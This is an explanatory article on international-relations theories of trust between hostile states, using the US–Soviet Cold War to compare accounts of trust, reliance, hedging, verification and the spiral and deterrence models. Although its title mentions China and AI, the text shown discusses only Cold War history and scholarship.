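# Theories of trust between adversaries: the US–Soviet case and what it implies for the United States, China and AI

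## What was the US–Soviet rivalry, and why is it used to study trust?

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the alliances they led, from shortly after the Second World War until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The two governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, competed for influence on almost every continent and backed opposite sides in other countries' wars, though they never declared war on each other. They also negotiated treaties, some of which limited or abolished weapons they had aimed at each other. Theorists of trust between hostile states have drawn heavily on the case. Trust here means, roughly, a willingness to be vulnerable to a rival in the expectation that it will not exploit this.

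### The rivalry from 1945 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies, but their alliance broke down within about two years of victory. Soviet troops held Eastern Europe, where the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, put communist governments in power. He also pressed for gains in northern Iran and Turkey. According to *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001), American officials at first mainly feared that ruined economies would let communists take power in Western Europe through elections, subversion and unrest, and had little fear of a Soviet invasion. (Robert Jervis taught political science at Columbia University, and most later writers on trust between states start from his work.) By the end of 1949, Germany had split into two states, the United States had founded the NATO alliance with Canada and ten European countries, and Soviet scientists had tested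 an atomic bomb. In June 1950, North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's permission, and American troops fought there for three years.

Stalin died in March 1953. His successors had a growing nuclear arsenal. On Jervis's reading, they saw better prospects for lasting peace than Stalin had, but would not give up chances to expand outside Europe. An armistice stopped the fighting in Korea that summer, and in 1955 Soviet troops left Austria. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, wanted both calmer relations with Washington and the spread of revolution.

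The thaw gave way to a series of crises. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the dispute over it wrecked a summit in Paris. Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy met in Vienna in June 1961 and parted on bad terms. Two months later, East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. In October 1962, American planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The crisis that followed was probably the closest the two governments came to nuclear war. It ended when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

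Détente, from the French word for relaxation, was the calmer period that reached its height in the 1970s. The two sides held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from November 1969 to June 1979. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first accords in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a further treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979 (*SALT Treaties*). At Helsinki in 1975, governments from both blocs accepted the existing borders in Europe. Jervis observes that the outlines of a European settlement tolerable to both sides had existed since the early 1950s, but that the governments took almost a quarter of a century to put it into formal agreements.

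Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter responded by withdrawing the new SALT treaty from the Senate, boycotting the Moscow Olympics and banning grain sales, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1981–1991*. His successor, Ronald Reagan, expanded American forces. Reagan called the Soviet Union "an evil empire" on 8 March 1983 and proposed a missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative, on 23 March, according to the Ford Library Museum's timeline. That November, NATO staffs rehearsed the move to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet commanders took the possibility that it was cover for a real attack.

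Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and met Reagan at four summits over the next three years. Their meeting at Reykjavik in October 1986 broke down over Reagan's missile defence plan. But on 8 December 1987, according to the online history *The End of the Cold War*, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. In 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and Gorbachev did not send troops to save them. He met President George H. W. Bush at Malta that December and in 1990 accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union broke up fourteen months after German unification.

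### Four basic ideas

A government whose treaty partner cheats can complain, retaliate or give in, but no authority above states can enforce the treaty the way a court can enforce a contract. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a higher authority "anarchy", and they do not mean disorder by it.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau to explain why trust matters. Several hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers his share of the stag to a rabbit, so nobody has a motive to cheat. The hunt may still fail, because a hunter will stay only if he expects the others to stay. One companion may not understand the plan, another may not control himself when a rabbit runs past, and a third may leave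 because he doubts the first two. If anyone voices these suspicions, the rest become more likely to leave. A hunter who will starve if he misses his meal may also go for the rabbit, even though he prefers venison and thinks well of his companions.

The hunters rank the outcomes from best to worst as follows: everyone cooperates; I defect while the others cooperate; everyone defects; I cooperate while the others defect. A government with this ranking is a security seeker, which would rather live in peace with its rival than take advantage of it. Swapping the top two outcomes gives the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose). A government with that ranking is an expansionist state, which would most like to be armed while its rival is not. Outsiders cannot observe a government's ranking directly.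 Jervis adds that leaders who sincerely want peace today cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to want it in ten years, a difficulty that Rousseau's hunters did not face.

The security dilemma follows from this uncertainty. Jervis defines it as the situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and such a navy could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and seize its colonies. Before the First World War, British ministers thought their fleet was harmless because a victory at sea would not get a British army to Berlin, while a superior German fleet would open Britain to invasion. German leaders saw that the British fleet could threaten their colonies and trade, whatever British ministers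 intended.

Jervis finds the same pattern in Cold War Europe. He sees no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack on the West, at least after 1950. But they kept a larger army in Europe than they needed and arranged it for an offensive, so Western leaders assumed the worst. The United States built up its nuclear forces and widened its options for using them, which threatened the Soviet Union. Scholars dispute how far the whole Cold War fits this pattern, and Jervis himself thinks it fits only in part.

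One way out is arms control, in which rivals agree to limit the weapons they might use against each other. In the first SALT accords, for example, the two sides agreed to restrict defences against missiles. If one country had a shield that could stop most of the missiles its enemy had left after a surprise attack, it could strike first and survive the reply. Fearing this, the enemy would build more missiles to get through the shield, and the first country would then want a better shield. If both forgo the shield, each can still retaliate and has one less reason to build more weapons. The rivals remain hostile, and the agreement works only if neither builds a shield in secret.

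Verification lets each side check whether the other is cheating on an agreement. Under the SALT accords, each side used satellites to photograph the other's missile sites and count the launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The INF Treaty also let inspectors visit bases and watch crews destroy missiles. Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Jervis's 1978 article, written before the INF Treaty, offers a reason why checking helps. A country that could withstand its partner's cheating can wait to see what the partner does, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. Early warning of a breach makes cheating easier to withstand. Whether the resulting confidence is trust, or only reliance on the satellites, depends on how one defines the terms.

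### Why scholars use this case

By the late 1960s either side could have destroyed the other but neither could have prevented retaliation, so the stakes were about as high as they can be. Official papers on both sides also document extreme distrust. According to the historian Vladimir Pechatnov, whom Jervis quotes, Stalin's letters to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1945 show that he thought the British and Americans "hostile, duplicitous, and anti-Soviet at heart". In 1948 the first official American statement of Cold War aims called for reducing Soviet power and for a basic change in how the Soviet government behaved abroad. Yet the two governments went on to conclude SALT, the Helsinki accords and the INF Treaty, and explaining how they did so is a hard test for a theory of trust.

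The case also lets researchers study how trust changes over time. The same two countries remained the leading military powers from the 1940s to the end of the rivalry, but relations between them warmed and cooled several times, so a researcher can ask what else changed when the level of trust did. Historians have joined political scientists in this work. Speakers at the Wilson Center's 2011 conference in Washington, *Trust, but Verify*, examined how negotiators had checked the SALT and INF agreements. An essay collection of the same title argues that détente produced some limited trust between the superpowers, which eased tension and helped arms control but unsettled smaller states that depended on their alliance leaders for protection.

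The US–Soviet rivalry is also useful for studying trust because historians gained access to some Soviet government documents after 1991. Such documents can help explain a government's motives. Jervis argues that behaviour alone rarely reveals whether a government acted from fear or from hope of gain, because either can lead to the same hostile step. If it could, he remarks, the governments themselves would have recognised a security dilemma when they were in one. In 1950, for example, Western leaders took North Korea's attack as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand the communist world. Soviet papers now indicate that he approved the invasion only because he had become convinced that the United States would not resist. He was still willing to profit from aggression, but he was more cautious than Western leaders believed.

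Russian archives opened only in part, and their documents cannot settle arguments about American motives. Jervis makes this argument about motives against writers who expected the Soviet papers to refute critics of American policy. He also does not expect a clear verdict, since historians have not agreed about the origins of the First World War after a much longer search. The Cold War is also a single case, so scholars who shaped their theories on it cannot treat it as independent confirmation of them.

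### Three accounts of trust, and a doubt

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist who uses game theory, treats trust as a belief about what kind of rival one faces, which evidence can raise or lower. He asks how a government that would keep a bargain can convince a rival that has good reason to doubt it. Promises are not enough, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same ones. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) therefore examines costly signals, which are steps that an expansionist state would be unwilling to take. Its central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. A gesture can then be too risky for a cheat but acceptable to a government that wants the bargain. Kydd applies the model to Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West. His later book, *Trust and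 Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2005), extends the theory to the start of the Cold War as well as its end, and argues that states that mistrust each other enough may attack now for fear of being attacked later.

The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson asks why rivals with compatible aims so often fail to agree. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, calls such a failure a missed opportunity when at least one available agreement would have suited both sides better than none. She blames much of this on policy-makers who misjudge an opponent's motives and dismiss its cooperative proposals, and she uses social psychology to explain why they do so. Domestic politics can add to the problem, because leaders may find an external enemy useful at home. She proposes a series of small agreements, in which each side can test the other's good faith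 with little to lose, or unilateral concessions as part of a consistent policy. Her book *Anatomy of Mistrust* examines five possible turning points in US–Soviet relations and argues that the two sides' goals were often complementary.

Nicholas Wheeler (2018), in *Trusting Enemies*, argues that other scholars have looked for trust in the wrong place by studying states and individuals separately. He asks how two enemies caught in a spiral of fear can come to trust each other, and looks for the answer in the interactions between individual leaders. Face-to-face meetings, he argues, can create a bond in which each leader comes to care about the other's security and so reads the other's peaceful signals correctly. The leaders must first be open to the idea that the rival may be acting from fear, and that their own conduct may have caused it. Wheeler compares the United States and the Soviet Union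 under Gorbachev with India and Pakistan and with the United States and Iran. His reviewers in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) point out that only the US–Soviet case produced both such a bond and an agreement, so his account relies on the Cold War more than its three cases would suggest.

Offensive realists doubt that any of this can achieve much. They hold that leaders can never be sure of a rival's motives, and that prudent governments therefore seek as much power as they can get. Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame has developed the argument about motives in most detail, although he places it under the broader label of structural realism. His *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He gives his reasons in a 2015 International Security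 policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a few officials know a government's plans, and they have cause to hide them. Great powers seldom disarm enough to prove their intentions are peaceful, because doing so might leave them exposed. Even a correct reading of today's intentions goes out of date when leaders or circumstances change. Rosato also argues that leaders during the Cold War had little hope of knowing whether the Soviet Union sought security or dominance in Europe, since scholars with hindsight and the documents still cannot agree.

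Rosato concludes that the United States and China will compete intensely if China's rise continues, whatever their leaders say to each other. Kydd was one of four scholars who replied to him, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*. Kydd's theory requires only evidence strong enough to make cooperation worth the risk, not certainty about a rival. He and Rosato disagree about how much evidence of that strength a great power can ever give.

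## How does trust differ from cooperation and from reliance?

How much evidence trust requires depends on how trust is defined, and scholars' definitions conflict. In a hypothetical case, two hostile states, A and B, agree that neither will keep more than 1,000 missile launchers. Each photographs the other's launch sites by satellite and could resume building if it found extra launchers. Ten years later, both are still within the limit. A and B have cooperated, since each has limited its launchers for a shared benefit, but it is harder to say whether they trust each other.

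### Why cooperation does not prove trust

B may have kept the limit because it wants a stable balance and has no wish to cheat, because it expected A to spot new launchers within weeks and match them, or because it ran short of money. A's satellites would return the same pictures in every case. A can rely on B in all three, meaning it can count on B's behaviour while B's incentives last and the satellites work. If the satellites failed, a B that wanted a stable balance would probably keep the limit anyway, but a B that had feared detection probably would not.

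In his 2005 book, Kydd makes a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who would each rather cheat can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly and each expects the other to punish cheating. Kydd argues that trust has no role in such cooperation, because each player holds back from fear of punishment and doesn't believe that the other would pass up a safe chance to cheat.

*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes American officials who drew the most suspicious conclusion possible from this. Reagan's first administration accused Moscow of violating the 1972 SALT accords. Even where they had no direct evidence, its hardliners assumed that a Marxist-Leninist government would cheat, and they read Soviet compliance as an attempt to look trustworthy while hiding violations. This reasoning has some force, because a state waiting for a better moment to cheat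 would comply while its rival was watching. But applied without limit, it makes anything the Soviet Union did evidence of bad faith.

Trust can also exist without cooperation. A's leader may believe that B's leader is entirely honest and still reject a treaty because the terms are poor or because A's legislature would vote it down.

### Five definitions applied to the missile limit

Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather reciprocate cooperation than exploit it, so A's trust is a probability between zero and one. Suppose A is 95 per cent sure that B will respect the limit this year, but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that B prefers mutual restraint to cheating successfully. On Kydd's definition, A's trust in B is 20 per cent. The 95 per cent figure also reflects A's confidence in its satellites and in its own power to respond. Because early warning limits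 the damage from misjudging B, A can sign this treaty with less trust than it would need for an unmonitored one.

The political scientist Aaron Hoffman defines trust as more than a belief. It is a willingness to place one's interests under someone else's control in a particular context, based on an uncertain belief that the other will protect those interests, even if it must sacrifice something to do so. Satellite monitoring lets A keep most of its control, but B could still hide spare missiles inside factories. If A accepts this gap because it expects B not to exploit it, even when cheating would benefit B, then A trusts B on this one matter, in Hoffman's sense. If A accepts the gap because a few hidden missiles would not change the military balance, it has put nothing important under B's control.

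Russell Hardin, another political scientist, called his version "encapsulated interest". In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, quoted in the terminology database of the InterPARES Trust research project, he explains that I trust you when I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, namely that you value our relationship and want it to continue. Hardin's definition fits if B stays within the limit because it hopes for further treaties and trade with A, and A knows this, but not if B has simply run out of money, since its restraint then has nothing to do with A.

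If B cooperates with A because it fears a new arms race, it is unclear whether A trusts B or only relies on it. B wants to keep A's goodwill, but only because A can hurt it. Lawrence Becker objected that expectations of the kind Hardin describes come down to knowledge and power. Henry Farrell replies in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that Becker oversimplifies considerably. But the objection is serious for hostile states, because A knows what B needs and can take it away. A sceptic could fairly describe the arrangement as reliance on B's incentives.

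The philosopher Annette Baier drew the line between trust and reliance that most later writers use. Her *Trust and Antitrust* starts from the fact that people cannot personally guard everything they care about, so they must leave some of it with others. As a first approximation, she described trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will. On her view, to trust people is to depend on their goodwill, and it is not enough that they behave well out of fear or by accident. People can also rely on things that have no goodwill, such as a chair, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

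She adds that someone who trusts can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, many later philosophers have dropped "or at least let down" and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. The phrase is worth keeping for relations between states. If B misses a deadline for dismantling launchers because its railways are in chaos, A may feel let down without concluding that B has betrayed it. If A had relied only on B's fear of detection and B then built a new missile site, A would have miscalculated. It might be alarmed, but it would have little reason to feel wronged.

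A treaty checked by satellite looks like reliance rather than trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others, giving them no chance to prove themselves trustworthy, may rely on them but do not trust them.

Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* describes the fullest form of trust between leaders as a suspension of calculation, in which a leader no longer weighs the odds that the other will cheat. A leader who puts those odds at one in a hundred is still calculating. To apply this definition to the missile limit, a researcher would need to know what A's leader thinks when the monthly satellite report arrives. He might not think about cheating at all, even though his air force still routinely takes the photographs. This trust is between two people, and their governments may not share it. Jervis and colleagues observe that officials who lack the personal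 relationship may dissent powerfully.

Balzacq (2022), in *Renewing the Study of Trust in World Politics*, argues that trust based on judgement and trust based on feeling are better seen as two dimensions of one relationship, present in varying degrees, than as separate kinds of trust. That may well be an accurate description, but Kydd's and Wheeler's definitions still lead to different expectations when bad news arrives. If a photograph shows unexplained digging near one of B's bases, a leader whose trust is an estimate of probability will lower the estimate. A leader who has stopped calculating may look for an innocent explanation, which protects the treaty from false alarms but also makes patient cheating easier.

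### Does a trusting government feel vulnerable?

Scholars in several disciplines now treat Denise Rousseau and her co-researchers' definition of trust as standard. They define it as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. For Hoffman, trust also requires acting on that intention. Keating and Ruzicka (2014) argue in *Trusting relationships in international politics* that scholars who take this approach are looking for the wrong thing.

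Keating and Ruzicka argue that trust reduces or removes the sense of risk, so a government in a trusting relationship will feel little or no vulnerability. On this view, if A's ministers list the ways B could hurt them, assess the danger and sign a treaty anyway, they are making a calculated bet rather than trusting B. To identify trust, Keating and Ruzicka look at hedging, meaning the precautions a state takes in case its partner lets it down, rather than at cooperation or friendly language. A could hedge against B by keeping a missile factory ready to reopen or by writing an exit clause into the treaty. On their account, a state shows trust when it declines to take such precautions or gives up the ones it has.

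They apply the approach to two relationships. They argue that, by the older indicators, the United States and the Soviet Union would appear to have trusted each other when they did not. In the US–Japanese alliance, they find a trusting relationship developing. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, uses a similar measure for Europe's microstates over the past few centuries. He finds that most of them hedged, accepting only arrangements with opt-out clauses, a large share in joint decisions, or expiry dates. If very small states take such care even with their established partners, hedging between two nuclear superpowers is unsurprising and reveals less about their relationship than it might seem to.

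Wheeler and colleagues defend vulnerability as the test of trust. They accept that old friends such as Britain and the United States may not always be conscious of depending on each other. But when trust is only starting to develop, a leader may know that he is exposed and not be troubled by it, because he trusts the other side. Keating and Ruzicka's account does not allow for this. In such cases, Wheeler and colleagues look for a willingness to accept new vulnerabilities or to live with existing ones. They add that vulnerability is a matter of perception, which no outsider can measure objectively. A leader may feel vulnerable because he doubts the other leader's intentions, or because he believes the other leader means well but might be stopped by a parliament or a rival faction.

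Both sides of the dispute can draw on Baier. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explains that by "accepted vulnerability" she did not mean that trust must begin with a voluntary act, or that the truster must imagine being betrayed. People can therefore trust without feeling exposed, as Keating and Ruzicka hold, but her explanation does not rule out trusting while aware of the risk.

In practice, the same act often meets both tests. If A demolishes its reserve missile factory, it removes a hedge and accepts a new vulnerability. The tests still differ on how much hedging is compatible with trust, and here the vulnerability test seems better suited to enemies. Enemies start with their precautions already in place and give them up slowly, if at all. A's leader may also have good reason to keep some precautions even if he trusts his counterpart completely, because the counterpart will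 one day leave office.

### Does verification replace trust or require it?

Reagan's proverb "trust, but verify" implies that trust and verification are separate things that work well together. Wheeler and colleagues reject this view and set out two others.

On one view, verification is a substitute for trust, and the more checking a government demands, the less it trusts the other side. Most American policy in the Cold War followed this logic. Officials assumed that Soviet leaders might sign a treaty intending to break it, or might sign sincerely and change their minds later. Verification was meant to expose any militarily significant breach in time for the United States to respond. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in the same way, as "based exclusively on verification and proof". A strong argument for this view is that it explains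 how enemies can sign treaties without thinking well of each other, as long as each expects to catch cheating early.

Verification still works only if the government doing the checking is willing to believe a clean result. Allan Krass, writing in 1985 about the first Reagan administration, argued that verification could never build trust among officials who took hidden cheating for granted. It would only lead them to demand more verification and to distrust more. If A's ministers treat every photograph of an empty field as proof of good camouflage, no number of satellites can substitute for trust.

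Wheeler and colleagues defend the other view, that states accept intrusive verification only once they have some trust. They argue that a leader who lets foreign inspectors into his country's military sites gives his opponents at home grounds to attack him, so he will do it only if he expects the other side not to take advantage. In 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building in Europe, Gorbachev instructed his negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to accept on-site inspections. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed him, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused Grinevsky of treason. Gorbachev accepted inspections again in the negotiations for the INF Treaty, and Wheeler and colleagues argue that he did so because he had come to trust Reagan.

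Soviet diplomats claimed for years that arms agreements needed a degree of mutual trust. One of them, Viktor Israelyan, told a disarmament committee in Geneva in 1981 that verification should not rest on "total distrust". The claim suited a government that did not want inspectors on its territory, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

Some scholars reply that Soviet concessions in these years carried little risk, because a huge nuclear arsenal left a wide margin of safety. Wheeler and colleagues answer that leaders themselves decide what counts as vulnerability, and that Soviet commanders plainly felt vulnerable. But Gorbachev may have felt quite safe even if his commanders did not. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev listed among Gorbachev's motives a belief that nobody would attack the Soviet Union, and a leader who believes that can admit inspectors without trusting Reagan in particular.

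The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different risks. A's satellites can pass over B without its consent. B only has to promise not to blind them, and A would soon notice if B broke that promise. Checking of this kind can replace trust between governments that are deeply suspicious of each other. If A asks to send inspectors into B's factories, B has to consider whether A will use the visits to choose bombing targets, and B's answer depends partly on what it believes about A's motives. A single agreement can also involve both checking and trust. Wheeler and colleagues concede that Reagan and Gorbachev could not have done without inspections, since each had to win the support of officials who were deeply suspicious of the other leader.

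### How a historian could tell trust from reliance

Private records are the obvious place to start when distinguishing trust from reliance, since leaders have less reason to perform when the rival cannot hear them. A historian would look for the reasons they gave for expecting the other side to comply. "They know we would catch them" expresses reliance, while "he would not do that to us" comes closer to trust. Private records can also reveal distrust hidden by public courtesy. In an internal memorandum early in Gorbachev's rule, Reagan described him as "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals".

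But leaders also tailor what they say in private to their listeners, and they remember events more favorably after a success. Gorbachev met the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in Moscow in April 1987. In memoirs published in 1996, he called the meeting a milestone and remembered Shultz as a man who sincerely wanted to sustain the dialogue. Wheeler and colleagues compared this with his report to the Politburo at the time, in which he complained that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the military-industrial complex. The report is probably the better guide to his mood that spring, but some of the colleagues he was addressing preferred confrontation, so he had reason to sound tough. Suspension of calculation is even harder to document, because a leader who has stopped worrying about betrayal is unlikely to write that down.

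Hedging is easier to trace. Historians can read treaty clauses, budgets and, eventually, war plans, and a government cannot easily fake the closure of a factory that its rival can photograph. But historians cannot tell a state's motive from whether it closed a factory. State A may have shut its reserve missile plant to save money, or kept it open because it feared a third country or because the plant's workers had votes. Some precautions are also secret, so a state can drop the hedges its rival sees and keep others hidden.

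Discretion is the evidence closest to Hoffman's definition. A grants B discretion when it leaves to B's judgement something it could have checked or controlled, for example by accepting B's own explanation of the digging near its base, or photographing the launch sites once a year when it could do so every week. Before satellites, neither superpower could reliably count the other's missiles, so leaving them uncounted was not discretion. Discretion may also show only that the stakes were low. Vague treaty wording leaves room for judgement too, but often because the negotiators could not agree on anything more precise.

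The best evidence of trust would be a free choice with a recorded reason. If A's leader turned down a cheap new satellite that could see into B's factories, a historian would want the minutes of the meeting to learn why. The leader might have said that B would never hide missiles there, that B would see the launch and take offence, or that a few hidden missiles did not matter. Only the first reason would express trust in B.

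## Was Cold War hostility a spiral of fear or a response to aggression?

Distrust of a rival can be a mistake or an accurate judgement of a dangerous government. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two models of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, two states that mainly want safety frighten each other into hostility. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and takes concessions as a sign of weakness. If the spiral model fits the early Cold War, American and Soviet leaders largely misread each other. If the deterrence model fits, Western leaders had good reason to distrust Stalin.

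### Two models with opposite remedies

Suppose two states, A and B, want only to be safe. A buys bombers in case B attacks. B's ministers can see the bombers but not A's reasons for buying them, so they buy bombers too. A's ministers know they mean no harm and assume B's ministers know it as well, so they see B's purchase as unprovoked hostility. They decide they had bought too few bombers and order more. B's ministers reason the same way, and the two states can end up close to war even though they have only minor quarrels.

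A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lists habits that may keep a spiral going. Leaders tend to excuse their own aggressive acts as forced on them by the other side. Schoolbooks flatter the nation, so citizens don't learn what their country did to its neighbours and mistake the neighbours' complaints for malice. Governments overestimate how often a threatened state will give in.

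Now suppose that B wants to dominate A. A hands over a border province, hoping to satisfy B. B's leaders conclude that A acted out of fear, and they demand another province. When A finally warns that it will fight, they do not believe the warning and invade. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler trace this model to John Herz, the political scientist who introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Herz thought that ambition might have driven Nazi Germany, and that deterrence was the only answer to ambition. Booth and Wheeler trace the spiral model to the British historian Herbert Butterfield, who wrote about fear between states at about the same time.

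Conciliation is the remedy for a spiral of fear, but on the deterrence model it encourages an aggressor. The remedy for an aggressor is an early and credible threat, which on the spiral model turns a nervous neighbour into an enemy. A leader who applies the wrong model will therefore make matters worse, and may not notice, because if a rival behaves worse after being threatened, hardliners can always say that the threats were too weak.

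An arms build-up does not help a leader choose between the models, because a frightened state and an aggressor might buy the same bombers. In a passage of his 1976 book quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of student notes, Jervis advised people debating policy to ask what conduct by the adversary would count as evidence.

The word "spiral" also covers two different processes. Jervis told Booth and Wheeler in 2014 that he regarded the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserves "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and puts tragic spirals that come from competition for security in a separate category. The distinction matters for trust because better information may calm adversaries who misperceive each other. But if each correctly sees that the other might become dangerous in ten years, they may go on arming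 even with perfect information about today.

### What evidence could separate the models

Private records can also help distinguish the two explanations. If the rivalry was a spiral, leaders on both sides should have told their colleagues that they feared attack, regretted the conflict and would settle for what they held. An expansionist leader should have talked more about opportunities to gain territory or influence. But fearful and expansionist leaders may both call the rival aggressive, and Soviet officials described capitalist states that way as a matter of doctrine. Jervis finds that Soviet analyses of the Western threat are often vague and open to several readings.

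How a government responded to concessions is another clue to its motives. A security seeker should eventually reciprocate a real concession, though it may suspect a trick at first. An expansionist government should accept it and ask for more. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately told an American correspondent that Western concessions would lead to further demands. Litvinov knew the system well, but he was predicting Stalin's behavior, and a prediction is weaker evidence than Stalin's response to an actual concession.

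The best test may be whether a government expanded where it thought expansion was safe. But Jervis cautions that almost any state will improve its position if it can do so with almost no effort or risk. He calls a state aggressive only if it will also make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand. A historian therefore has to find out how dangerous the leader thought a move was, and later events are a poor guide to that.

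### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that Jervis's two models leave out some kinds of rival. He calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety, and he treats greed and insecurity as separate qualities that vary in degree. The spiral model describes a rival that is insecure but not greedy, while the deterrence model describes one that is greedy, feels secure and knows that the defender has no aggressive aims toward it. Glaser thinks the most important omission is a state that is both greedy and insecure.

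A firm policy can both deter and provoke a rival that is ambitious and afraid. If state A moves tank divisions to its border with state B, B's leaders may give up hope of an easy conquest. But the tanks could also invade B, and a frightened B will be less willing to compromise and more tempted to strike first. Concessions may calm B's fears but encourage its ambitions. A therefore needs to consider what its forces could do to B, as well as how strong they are. Minefields and anti-tank weapons would stop B's army without threatening its cities. An arms control agreement might serve the same purpose.

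Glaser adds that poor judgment can make a government both greedy and insecure. Such a government may justify a conquest as self-defence and come to believe its own justification. It may also fail to see that its conquests provoked the alliance it now fears.

His comment on Germany before 1914 applies just as well to Stalin. To refute the spiral model, a critic would have to show both that German leaders wanted to expand, or even wanted a war, and that insecurity was not their reason.

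### The disputes of 1945 to 1950

German armies had invaded Russia through Eastern Europe twice in thirty years, and about 27 million Soviet citizens died in the Second World War. Stalin could have wanted obedient governments along that route without wanting anything further west. President Franklin Roosevelt hoped to satisfy him with a loose sphere of influence, in which Poland and its neighbours would run many of their own affairs but adopt no policy that threatened Moscow. Finland later had something close to this arrangement.

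Jervis doubts it could have lasted elsewhere. Stalin tolerated almost no dissent, local populations were deeply hostile to the Soviet Union, and few local politicians were strong enough to govern on terms Moscow would accept. Even a purely defensive Stalin might have ended up with the police states that frightened the West, so Eastern Europe is weak evidence for either model.

**Iran and Turkey.** Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the March 1946 deadline set by a wartime agreement, then left that spring under American and British pressure. Moscow also demanded bases at the Turkish Straits and land in eastern Turkey, but got neither. Jervis allows that Stalin may have wanted only Iranian oil, which Western governments wanted too, and that some of the pressure on Turkey came from ordinary security concerns. But success in either place would probably have led to further gains, as Stalin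 must have realised.

Stalin's successor, Khrushchev, told a closed meeting of the party's Central Committee in 1957 that the policy had been "literally a stupidity" because it drove both countries towards the United States and Britain. He was almost certainly right, but he did not say whether he objected to the policy's aim or only to its clumsiness. The episode fits the deterrence model because Stalin pressed weak neighbours and drew back when stronger powers resisted. It also fits Glaser's account of a government whose greed surrounds it with enemies.

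The Marshall Plan is perhaps the best case for a spiral of fear. In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered economic aid to Europe, including the Soviet bloc. Molotov walked out of the Paris talks on the offer, and Moscow made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse it. American officials wanted to keep hungry voters from turning to communist parties, while Stalin could see that American money might draw Eastern Europe out of his control. Several historians, including Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky, have linked the plan to a sharp rise in his fear, though Jervis notes one document in which Stalin expresses a different view. Even if the fear was real, part of it was about losing control of countries he had taken against their will.

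**Berlin.** In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany, a step towards a West German state. Soviet forces then cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. American and British aircraft supplied those sectors until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet pilots harassed the aircraft but did not shoot them down, so Stalin evidently did not want a war. He may have been trying to stop the revival of Germany, which had recently invaded the Soviet Union, or to push his rivals out of an exposed position. The blockade would have served both aims.

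Germany would have been a problem even if both superpowers had been peaceful. Jervis argues that a united, neutral Germany would have sought nuclear weapons and the freedom to lean towards one side, which would have alarmed the other. He thinks dividing the country gave each superpower a stake in the existing order.

Of these cases, Stalin's approval of the North Korean invasion of South Korea comes closest to expansion where expansion seemed safe. Jervis finds it harder to explain as a search for security than Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey. Documents that Kathryn Weathersby published in the 1990s show that Stalin was counting on American inaction. This supports the deterrence model in one respect, because a clear warning might have changed his mind.

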